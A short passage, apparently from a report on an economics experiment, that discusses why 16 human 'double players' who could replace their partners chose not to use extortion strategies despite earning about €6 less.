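The best evidence that players wanted equality comes from the 16 double players who could replace their partners but did not become extortioners. They earned half a point less per interaction than the extortioners, or about €6 less over the whole game. Most double players said afterwards that they knew they were in the stronger position, so ignorance probably does not explain why so many chose not to extort. But some may have doubted that extortion would earn them more, and the experiment did not measure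 their expectations.
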